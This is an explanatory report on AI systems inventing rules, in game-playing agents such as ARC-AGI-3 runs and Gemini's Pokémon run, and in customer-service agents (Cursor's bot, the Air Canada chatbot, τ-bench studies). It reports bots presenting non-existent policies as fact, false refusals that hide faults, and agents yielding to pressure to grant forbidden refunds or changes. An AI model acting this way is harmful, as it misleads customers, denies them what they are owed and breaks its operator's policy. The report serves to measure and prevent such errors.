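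Agents may not do this arithmetic, but it shows what a test needs to do. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of one open-weight model on the 25 public games, similarly notes that completing a level can leave competing explanations unresolved. It adds that checks use computation and exploratory moves lower the score. If people finish a level in 20 actions, an agent that takes the same 20 plus two clicks for testing scores (20/22)², or 83%, instead of 100%. The test is worth those lost points if the rule turns out to be false and five more levels depend on it.

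### False rules in an agent's notes

A long game produces more text than a model can process at once, so agents write notes and summaries for themselves. An agent that is 80% confident in a rule might write "clicking teleports the character" and leave out the 80%. If it later treats the note as certain, the formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0), or 100%, even after the click on empty floor, and no further test can change that.

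The best-known example is in Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes the model playing Pokémon Blue through software that an independent developer built. A thirsty guard blocks the road, and the player has to give him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the player has to bring him a special tea that doesn't exist in the original game. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded several times that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

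"You need the tea to pass" is an invented restriction in the game Gemini was playing, although it may seem more like a confusion because it is a real rule of a closely related game. The game gave Gemini little evidence against it. If the agent goes back to the guard without a drink, he turns it away, as he would under either version of the rule. Failing to find the tea in one building is weak evidence, because the tea might be in the next. Buying a bottle of water and offering it to the guard would have shown that the tea was unnecessary, but an agent that is sure it needs the tea has no reason to try.

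False information can then enter both the agent's goals and its summary of the game, which Google's report calls "context poisoning." The agent reread both constantly, so one mistake supported the other, and such errors could take a very long time to undo. For a second run, the prompt told the model to play as if new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several confusions with other Pokémon games, but the report acknowledges that it may also have kept the model from using true knowledge in a few important places. The evidence is useful but anecdotal, because there was only one run of each kind and no count of false beliefs.

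Notes can also be true when an agent writes them and false later. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited stored memories, some of them constraints, and could check only one or two before acting. With one check, they chose the constraint that needed checking only 0.3% of the time. Dates alone raised this by about 2 points. A general rule about what to check raised it to 43.7%, only a little better than picking at random among the three stored constraints. With two checks, the same rule raised the rate by about 90 points. So an agent that could discover that a restriction no longer exists may check something else instead.

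### Later models and what they keep

A model's harness is the software that supplies its memory, tools and action format. Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

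When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a better score, but the comparison is fair because the model and the games stayed the same.

This also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis of the earlier models. The reviewers concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on confident but wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. But a model that loses its reasoning after each move would likely keep reconsidering which game it is playing, so the harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's switching between Tetris and Pong.

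ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The newer figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All are for games the foundation keeps private.

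| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't list the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the gap from its standard score suggests it was the Provider Adapter. Gemini 4 Carbon, also from November, scored 99.1%. Smaller, cheaper models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

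Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning affected its scores more than changing the amount of reasoning did. It scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every effort setting, including none, but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

Agents also write down rules differently now. GPT-6 Astra used a shorthand resembling algebra to record where objects were, how they interacted and which steps came next. A claim like "the top row shows progress" is much harder to leave vague in a formula that has to predict the next screen than in prose. When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, one program checked its predictions against what actually happened.

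Other developers built that check into the harness:

- In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent attaches a written prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch is also an experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games this way.
- Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against the record of play. Their 99% keeps the better of two attempts on games where the first attempt scored below 80.
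- The agent that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* tests its hypotheses with short batches of actions and files the results as confirmed rules or ruled-out hypotheses. It scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card.
- *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes a gate for notes in general. A rule enters the agent's memory only after tests designed to prove it false, and the agent keeps a record of those tests and of any later violations.

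Keeping a list of ruled-out hypotheses is a sensible response to the failure in ar25, where Opus abandoned correct rules for false ones. An agent that has written "clicking on empty floor does nothing" is less likely to return to the teleporting hypothesis 200 steps later. An agent can go further by keeping the evidence itself. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for research papers in the 2026 ARC Prize with a method that stores everything the agent saw and did and lets it search this record with code.

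It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from testing rules. These harnesses also include memory, code and planning, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. *Guessing Without Momentum* adds that a harness can make a model check more without helping it complete more levels. The evidence that preserving reasoning helps is better, because OpenAI changed little else, but nobody counted false beliefs before and after the change.

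### How people compare

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, did count false beliefs. They had 64 paid participants play the public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud, which produced 144 winning runs. They compared these with 119 winning runs by agents in three advanced harnesses, including the one built by Zeng and colleagues. The agents' models were mostly from mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

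A false conclusion counted only if it conflicted with how the game worked and the player had accepted it, not just guessed it.

| | Agents, 119 winning runs | People, 144 winning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted false conclusions | 593 | 15 |
| Of these, later corrected | 451 (76%) | 11 (73%) |
| Times a player didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation | 29 | 79 |
| Times the goal was unknown | 83 | 57 |
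| Of these, times the player had a candidate goal | 79 (95%) | 36 (63%) |

The agents accepted about five false conclusions per run, while the people accepted about one in every ten runs. This doesn't show that agents are nearly 50 times as prone to false rules, because the counts leave out any false rules that people believed but never mentioned. Liu, Warrier and colleagues point out that agents put their understanding into explicit reasoning, code and notes, where mistakes are easy to find, while people don't say everything they think.

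Both groups also include only winners. The researchers left out six losing runs by these agents, and their human data don't include the people who gave up or ran out of time. Players who held on to a false rule until the end are the most likely to be missing, so the true share of corrected errors is probably lower for both groups. The labelling is another weakness, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of it. The study reports spot checks of its other labels, but none for the errors.

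Some findings hold up better. The 142 agent errors with no recorded correction all come from runs that the agent won. That is more than one per run, so an agent can win an entire game, not just an easy first level, while believing something false about it. These errors include both distorted and invented rules, which the study doesn't separate.

The lower rows of the table also show that people more often admitted they didn't understand a rule without guessing at it, while agents that didn't know the goal nearly always proposed one. The agents' behavior resembles the habit of answering when "I don't know" would be better, although differences in how much each group puts into words could explain part of the gap.

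The one human error the study describes in detail is an invented restriction. A participant in cn04, the game in which Opus imagined progress in the top row, thought a shape's length could change only after the shape entered another one. The participant later found that clicking the shape's white endpoint was enough, and retracted the explanation.

Comparisons to familiar games seem to have helped players as often as they misled them. People drew analogies to things outside the game in 26% of their runs, and agents did so in 22% of theirs. One participant thought an object was a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, tested the idea, and dropped it. One agent treated a game as a version of peg solitaire and won. The losing runs that ARC Prize reviewed contain the same sort of comparison. The outcome probably depends on whether the player drops the comparison when it stops fitting the game.

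The study also recorded how often agents abandoned a rule they had already got right, as Opus did in ar25. GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of 221 rules (25%) when it had only its notes, and 4 of 132 (3%) when the harness preserved its reasoning. The rate was about 4% in three other sets of runs, all with advanced harnesses. The difference may arise because short notes lose the reasons for a rule. But outsiders can't see the preserved reasoning, so they may miss some changes of mind, and the researchers warn against comparing these rates closely.

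### Is explaining a game like playing one?

A model that explains a rulebook and an agent that explores a game both fill gaps from prior knowledge. Gemini's false belief that it needed the tea could just as easily have appeared in a written guide to Pokémon Blue. Both can also form a coherent but wrong account and then build on it.

Playing a game differs from explaining it mainly in that a player gets feedback after every move, while an explainer usually gets none after a sentence. In the think-aloud study, agents corrected about three quarters of their recorded false conclusions, and they could do so because they went on playing. An explanation reflects the agent's beliefs at one moment, including those it would have dropped after more play, so any correction has to come from the user.

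Having the rulebook in the prompt helps, because the model can look for the sentence that supports each rule. But the model can still write a rule that has no basis in the text and get no signal that it is wrong, whereas a player who tries an impossible move sees it fail.

Playing doesn't reliably correct false rules either, because it exposes some much better than others. An agent with an invented permission tries the move and sees it fail, but an agent with an invented restriction avoids the move and so never finds out that it was legal. Someone can play the stone game under the no-repeat rule for years without learning that the rule is false. Each game is like the first row of the belief table. Players discover such errors by accident, as the participant in cn04 may have done, or by deliberately breaking the rule. Breaking a supposed rule takes a couple of clicks in a puzzle game, but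 people are less willing to try it at a card table or in an office with a refund policy.

Prior knowledge also plays a different role in the two tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to be unlike existing ones, so an analogy to a known game is unlikely to hold and often fails quickly. A real card game has dozens of close relatives, and most of what a model carries over from them will be true. The Pokémon case is a better guide to explanation in this respect, because the remake matches the original in almost everything except the tea.

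For these reasons, the rise from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that AI explanations contain fewer invented rules. An agent can score well by ending up with a good enough account of the game, however many bad ones it went through first, but an explainer has to be right the first time. If someone had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how to get past the thirsty guard and it had recommended the tea, that person, rather than the model, would have spent hours looking for it.

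## What happens when an agent invents company policy?

When a company's agent invents a rule, a customer may lose something they are owed, or the company may have to pay for a promise it never meant to make. Rulings in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for false AI answers. The standard tests of policy following mainly check whether the agent left the company's records in the right state. They can catch a forbidden refund, but they often miss a refusal based on a false rule, and they mark some agents wrong where the policy was unclear. None of them reports how often agents invent policies.

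### A false login rule and a false refund rule

In April 2025, customers of the code editor Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. As Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*, those who asked for help got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which would in effect have limited customers to one logged-in device at a time. The policy did not exist, and Sam was a bot. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell later apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

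The invented restriction did extra harm because it hid a fault. People report software they think is broken, but if they think it is working as intended, they have nothing to report and can only accept the rule or leave.

Air Canada's chatbot made the opposite mistake. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, records the exchange. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of CA$1,630.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused it.

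The chatbot's answer was an invented permission, though it may not have come from a language model. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, when many such bots gave scripted answers. The case is therefore better evidence about who is liable for a false rule than about how models invent one.

### Who is responsible for a false policy?

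Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The second point was easy to prove because an airline employee had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words".

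Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also said that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another and should not have to check one against the other. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because the airline never produced them.

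With taxes and charges, the two tickets would have cost CA$979.48 at the bereavement fare, so Moffatt's damages were 1,630.36 − 979.48 = CA$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to CA$812.02. Air Canada paid Moffatt about what it would have owed if the false rule had been real, but the decision did not change the policy for anyone else.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot* (2024), a post on a Canadian lawyer's website, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But lawyers still use it as a starting point. For example, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) opens with the case and asks how South African law would treat a chatbot's misleading statements.

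In June 2026, a German court applied similar reasoning to AI-written search summaries. The Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for summaries that linked two publishers to scams, a connection that none of the cited sources made, according to Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected the argument about the other webpage. The case concerned false claims about other businesses, not Google's own policies, and Google plans to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). More broadly, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots fill gaps with answers that sound like policy.

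The reasoning in *Moffatt* fits invented permissions better than invented restrictions. Customers who believe a false refusal may never discover the error and so have no reason to complain, whereas a false promise comes to light when a customer relies on it and the company refuses to keep it.

### How τ-bench tests policy following

The best-known test of whether agents follow a company's policy is τ-bench (tau-bench), which the company Sierra released in 2024. The agent works in customer service for an imaginary airline or shop. It gets a policy document in ordinary English and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. Another language model plays the customer and has its own instructions, such as to keep asking for a refund. The later versions, τ²-bench (2025) and τ³-bench (2026), keep this basic design. There are 50 airline tasks, and τ²-bench has 114 retail tasks.

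*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a typical airline task, in which a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow them to cancel. The agent should look up the booking, see that it doesn't qualify, and refuse. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this case the booking should still be there, so an agent that cancelled it fails. Some tasks also check whether the agent gave the customer required information.

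Companies also need an agent to give the same answer every time, so many studies report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that solves a task in four of five attempts has a success rate of 80%. Its pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%, and its pass^5 is zero.

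### Refusals that pass for the wrong reason

The database comparison checks what the agent did, so it is weak at detecting false reasons. Suppose a customer asks to change the flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, so the database should end up unchanged.

| The agent's response | Database | Result | Invented rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because basic economy flights can't be changed | Unchanged | Pass | No |
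| Refuses because "no ticket can be changed within 14 days of departure" | Unchanged | Pass | Yes, a restriction |
| Sends an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass | No |
| Makes the change because "every customer gets one free change" | Changed | Fail | Yes, a permission |

The 14-day rule does no harm to this booking, but the customer may believe it the next time they hold a ticket they can change. If the agent should have changed this booking, the same false rule would have caused a failure, though the score wouldn't distinguish that failure from any other missed action.

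An audit from July 2025 shows how many tasks have this weakness. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. On those 19 tasks, a refusal would presumably have passed whatever reason the agent gave. An agent that scored 60% overall could get nearly two thirds of its score from such tasks. Passing them still means something for a working agent, because it has to resist a persistent customer, while a silent agent can't be persuaded.

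The Cursor and Air Canada bots would probably both have passed the same kind of check. Sam's email changed no customer's account. Air Canada's chatbot only described a refund, so the airline's records were correct when the conversation ended.

### What transcripts add to the scores

Reading the transcripts reveals problems that the scores don't show, including faults in the test itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. Language models flagged suspicious results, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected actions that were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

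Removing the faulty tasks, which were exactly half of the total, raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the removed tasks must therefore have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, so agents almost never solved them reliably. This is partly because the researchers started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But agents also made many real mistakes, since their average was still only 40.0% on the 25 tasks that passed the check.

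Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. They counted how often the agent gave way and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave way about four times as often. The count may include both agents that convinced themselves the policy had an exception, which would be an invented permission, and agents that knew the rule and broke it.

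Companies that use agents usually have no list of correct final databases, so they often ask another language model to read each conversation and judge it. Im tested such judges on 2,160 airline and retail conversations by agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The main judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the comparison failed.

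For a sample of 120 conversations, two people judged whether the agent had acted correctly. They confirmed 11 cases in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone, and 55 conversations that were correct in every respect. These are some of the results:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini without the policy | 10 | 1 |
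| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Database comparison | 0 | 9 |
| Check of whether a change was due and whether one happened | 0 | 2 |

Once GPT-5.6 Sol was given the policy, it caught every forbidden change, but it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. A judge could make that mistake by reading real rules too strictly or by inventing its own, and these counts don't distinguish between the two.

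The simple check in the last row did well at catching forbidden changes, but like the database comparison, it treats every refusal as correct when no change was due. Im's results therefore measure forbidden changes and other errors, not invented rules. Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Some of these changes may have come from invented permissions, and others from omitted rules.

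Newer models seem to break policies less often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found sound. They used a language model to search the transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and failures to resist customers trying to get round the policy. The most recent leading models had markedly fewer violations, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all models. But the models were still inconsistent, often succeeding at a task in one run and failing it in another. None of the four categories covers cases where an agent correctly refuses a request but bases the refusal on a false rule.

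### Correct in isolation, wrong in a conversation

An agent can have the policy in its prompt, be able to apply it, and still give a customer the wrong answer. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failures by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of task, including τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They identified the first error in each failure. Breaking a business rule accounted for 21% of GPT-4.1's airline failures, 42% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50% of o3's. Agents most often broke the rules on changing a reservation, which depend on the cabin, the customer's membership and when the customer bought the ticket.

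Song and colleagues found that the models could apply rules correctly when shown them in isolation, but had more trouble when the prompt also contained other information, such as the customer's requests and the results of database searches. Similarly, agents got comparisons and averages wrong in the middle of a task but could do them consistently when given only the relevant numbers. The researchers attribute these errors to distraction by irrelevant material. They don't report how often the models applied the rules correctly in isolation, and they analysed only 30 airline tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

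The study separates two kinds of error. Sometimes the agent did something forbidden, such as changing a flight that the customer wasn't allowed to change. In other cases it wrongly concluded that a valid action was forbidden, and might tell a customer that they couldn't upgrade an eligible ticket. The second kind looks like an invented restriction to the customer, but it also covers cases where the agent applied a real rule to the wrong ticket or forgot an exception.

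If distraction is the cause, adding more text to the prompt could make things worse even when all of it is true, so a company can't fix the problem just by supplying a complete policy. The problems with rare facts and familiar names are different because the model lacks the rule in those cases.

### When the policy itself has gaps

Some apparent errors are not the agent's fault, because the written policy doesn't match what the company wants or doesn't settle the case. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define a gap by comparing the written policy with the intended one. Each policy either permits or denies any given action in any given situation. The gap is the set of situations and actions on which the two disagree:

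Gap = {(situation, action) : written policy ≠ intended policy}

Inside the gap, an agent that follows the text perfectly still does the wrong thing. The researchers found three kinds of gap in τ-bench:

| Kind of gap | The written policy | What the researchers take as the intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancelling for health or weather reasons | Other unforeseen circumstances count too |
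| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item for a different option of the same product | They can exchange a defective item for an identical one |
| False dependency | Customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel can get a certificate | Eligible customers can get one without changing or cancelling |

They then wrote 21 airline and 9 retail tasks that depend on how the agent handles such gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was 66% on the original airline tasks and 1% on the new ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 62% to 30%. PolicyBank is a memory system for agents. When an agent fails a trial task, a developer explains what it should have done, and a second model revises the agent's notes on the rule involved. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on the new airline tasks to 74%, compared with 90% when people wrote the clarifications.

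The airline is fictional, so these results depend on who decides what it intended. Choi and colleagues inferred the intended policy from τ-bench's answer key in places where audits had found that the key contradicted the written policy. Gemini 3 Pro's 1% may therefore mean that it followed the text almost every time. Under a closed-world reading, refunding an insured customer because their plans changed would be an invented permission, and the test penalised agents for not inventing it. Once a developer has told the agent about the wider rule, that instruction is part of the governing text and the agent is correct to follow it.

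Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, argues more generally that problems caused by unclear policies can look like agent errors. Cao looked for places where the τ²-bench policies allow more than one defensible reading, then compared them with 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The airline policy had 15 such places and the retail policy had two. Those in the airline policy affected seven of its 50 tasks, and agents succeeded on these 37% of the time, compared with 51% on the rest. The two in the retail policy affected no tasks, because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions.

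The clearest example is the clause on delays, which lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 usually took this to mean that customers who keep their booking get nothing, but the answer key included a certificate for them. In one run of a task about a delayed flight, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights to meet the condition and then issued a $150 certificate, the amount in the answer key. It scored zero because the key didn't include the flight change. Sierra later reversed the answer in τ³-bench, so that a customer who doesn't want to change or cancel gets no certificate, which is the opposite of what Choi and colleagues treat as the airline's true intention.

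Another disputed clause forbids changing basic economy flights but lets those customers upgrade to a better cabin. It's unclear whether a customer can upgrade and then change the flight. The original answer key allowed this in one task and rejected it in another. In τ³-bench, the customer in one task asks for the upgrade and the customer in the other refuses it. The answers to these two tasks can both be right under one rule, because a customer who refuses to upgrade can't change the flight this way, although Cao describes them as opposite answers to the same question. The stronger criticism is that Sierra left the policy unchanged, so it's still unclear what a customer with no stated preference should get.

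Cao is right that some of the apparent errors are ambiguities. Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. If those seven had been picked at random, there would be only a 1.6% chance that all of them were among the revised tasks. People also struggle with these policies. In Im's study, the two annotators initially agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had complied with the policy, and in 74% after they had settled on a common criterion.

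But ambiguity explains only a small part of the failures. Cao's figures imply that the three models failed 305 of 600 airline runs, and that 53 of these failures (17%) were on the seven affected tasks. Some of the 53 had other causes, including several runs by Kimi-K2-Thinking that stopped after repeated software errors. Leaving out the affected tasks raises the overall success rate of GPT-5, the strongest of the three, from 60.0% to 64.5%, and raises the other two models' rates by less than a percentage point. Ambiguity could explain a larger share of failures on different tasks, since most of the unclear clauses didn't come up in these ones. The figures also depend on one person's judgment, made with help from AI tools, about which readings were defensible.

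An agent that chooses a defensible reading of company policy invents a rule only if it presents that reading as settled, for example by telling a customer that basic economy restrictions always continue to apply after an upgrade.

### What false rules cost

The three kinds of invented rule differ in who loses by them and in how likely anyone is to notice.

| | Restriction | Permission | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
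| Who loses | The customer, and later the company if the customer leaves | The company if it honours the promise, otherwise the customer | The customer, who wastes time or gives up |
| How it comes to light | The customer doubts the rule and checks | The customer asks for what the agent promised | The customer can't complete the step, or complains about it |
| Does a database check catch it? | Only if a change was due | Only if the agent acts on it | Only if the step affects the final records |
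| Example | Cursor's one-device rule | Air Canada's late refund | A refund form that doesn't exist |

When an agent invents a permission, the company usually has to pay for it, as Air Canada did after a customer produced a screenshot of its chatbot's answer. An invented restriction can save the company money for a while by reducing refunds, so the company has little reason to look for the error and may see the reduction as good news. Cursor's false rule came to light quickly because its customers were programmers who compared notes online, but a passenger wrongly refused a refund on a single flight has no such group to consult.

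An unnecessary step can also cause harm directly. For example, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights when the customer only wanted compensation, though this wasn't clearly an invented step because it followed a defensible reading of the clause.

Even a low rate of invention adds up. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of inventing a rule each time it makes a decision about policy, and that the decisions are independent. The chance that it invents nothing in 100 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one invented rule is about 63%. Other rates and numbers of decisions give these results:

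| Chance per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A gap in the policy may produce the same false rule every time someone asks about it, while other questions never cause trouble. Suppose the agent makes 100 decisions about one clause, with a 1% chance that it misreads the clause in all of them and a 99% chance that it misreads it in none. The chance of any invented rule is then 1%, compared with 63% if the errors were independent, but all 100 customers get the false rule when it occurs. On average, one customer in 100 is affected in both cases, but the company can spot a hundred customers with the same complaint more easily than isolated errors.

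Whether a person reviews the agent's work matters too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that someone using a coding assistant can reject a bad suggestion, while an unattended customer-service agent's output is final. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably might be useful to an employee who checks its answers, but unacceptable as that employee's replacement.

### Should an agent fill a gap or ask?

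The case for letting an agent fill gaps in a policy is that every policy has them. A policy that lets customers exchange a chair for one in another colour might not mention swapping a broken chair for an identical one. Most shop assistants would allow the swap, and customers would find it absurd if an agent refused. If the agent sent every such question to a person, customers would wait longer and the company would save little by using an agent.

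The case for asking is that agents don't know the company's unwritten habits and can't be sure what a manager would want. They also fill the same gap differently from one conversation to the next. When the same model repeated a task in Cao's study, its results varied 1.62 times as much on the seven unclear tasks as on the others. In one run, GPT-5 told a customer it couldn't cancel a reservation under the policy. In another run of the same task, it said the conditions applied only to cancelling for a refund. After *Moffatt*, a company that lets its agent guess may have to pay for the wrong guesses.

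Neither habit consistently scored better in Cao's tests. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the most cautious of the three models, did best on two tasks where the answer key listed refusal as correct. But it scored zero on a task where the key listed an upgrade followed by a flight change, partly because it treated the restriction as still in force after the upgrade. GPT-5 looked for workarounds more often, which raised its score on that task but lowered it on others. These scores depend on which actions the answer key counted as correct, so they can't show which habit is better for a real company.

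A better approach is to compare the costs. If q is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and A is the cost of asking a person, then guessing is cheaper when

q × L < A

Suppose asking takes $5 of an employee's time. The agent should then ask about a $10 credit if it is at least 50% likely to be wrong, and about a $650 refund if it is at least about 0.8% likely to be wrong. L, the loss from a wrong guess, should include the customer's losses as well as the company's, or the formula will favour wrongly refusing people who never complain. L should also be higher for actions that the company can't easily undo, such as giving up a seat on a full flight.

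This only works if the agent notices the gap and can roughly estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence ratings were generally better than earlier models' at separating successes from failures on τ-bench. But the models gave those ratings after finishing the task, and an agent needs to assess its uncertainty before it cancels a booking.

Silent correction, or repairing a text without mentioning it, is the worst way to fill a gap. The customer takes the guess for policy, and the company doesn't learn that its policy has a gap. An agent that decides to replace the broken chair can tell the customer that it is making an exception and record the case for a manager. If the manager disagrees, the company has lost one chair, and the next customer won't hear about a replacement policy that doesn't exist.

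## How can invented rules be prevented or caught?

A second model or a program can catch many invented rules by comparing an AI system's answers with the written rules. But these checks also reject true rules and permitted requests, and some contain invented rules themselves. Most of the measurements come from one fictional airline or from specially made games, and they usually count invented rules together with other errors.

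### Checking each claim against the text

To check an explanation, a person or a second model splits it into separate rules, looks for the clause behind each one, gives a verdict and revises the text. For the stone game, the result might look like this:

| Stated rule | Clause | Verdict | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Players take turns" | First sentence | Supported | Keep |
| "You may take up to three stones" | First sentence, which allows one or two | Contradicted | Correct the number |
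| "You may not take two twice in a row" | None | Absent | Delete |
| "You can't refuse to move forever" | None, but every player assumes it | Implied | Keep |

The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because the rulebook has no clause for either rule. Showing that a rule is absent also takes more work than showing that the rulebook contradicts it, since the checker has to read the whole rulebook. A checker that sees only passages selected by a search program will call a real rule absent whenever the search misses it.

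Asking the model to cite a clause for every rule makes checking quicker but doesn't replace it. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Anyone who compared the two would have found the mistake, but the link probably made the answer look more reliable.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 stated rules, of which 50 are invented. Its checker catches 90% of the invented rules but also flags 5% of the true ones. It therefore flags 45 invented rules and about 48 true ones (0.05 × 950). If the company deletes every flagged rule, 5 invented rules will remain and about 48 true ones will be missing, for a total of about 53 errors, compared with 50 at the start.

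A flag should therefore lead to a second look. A person would have to reread about 93 rules instead of 1,000, which is a large saving, but the share of flags that turn out to be right depends on how common inventions are:

| Invented rules per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True rules flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% |

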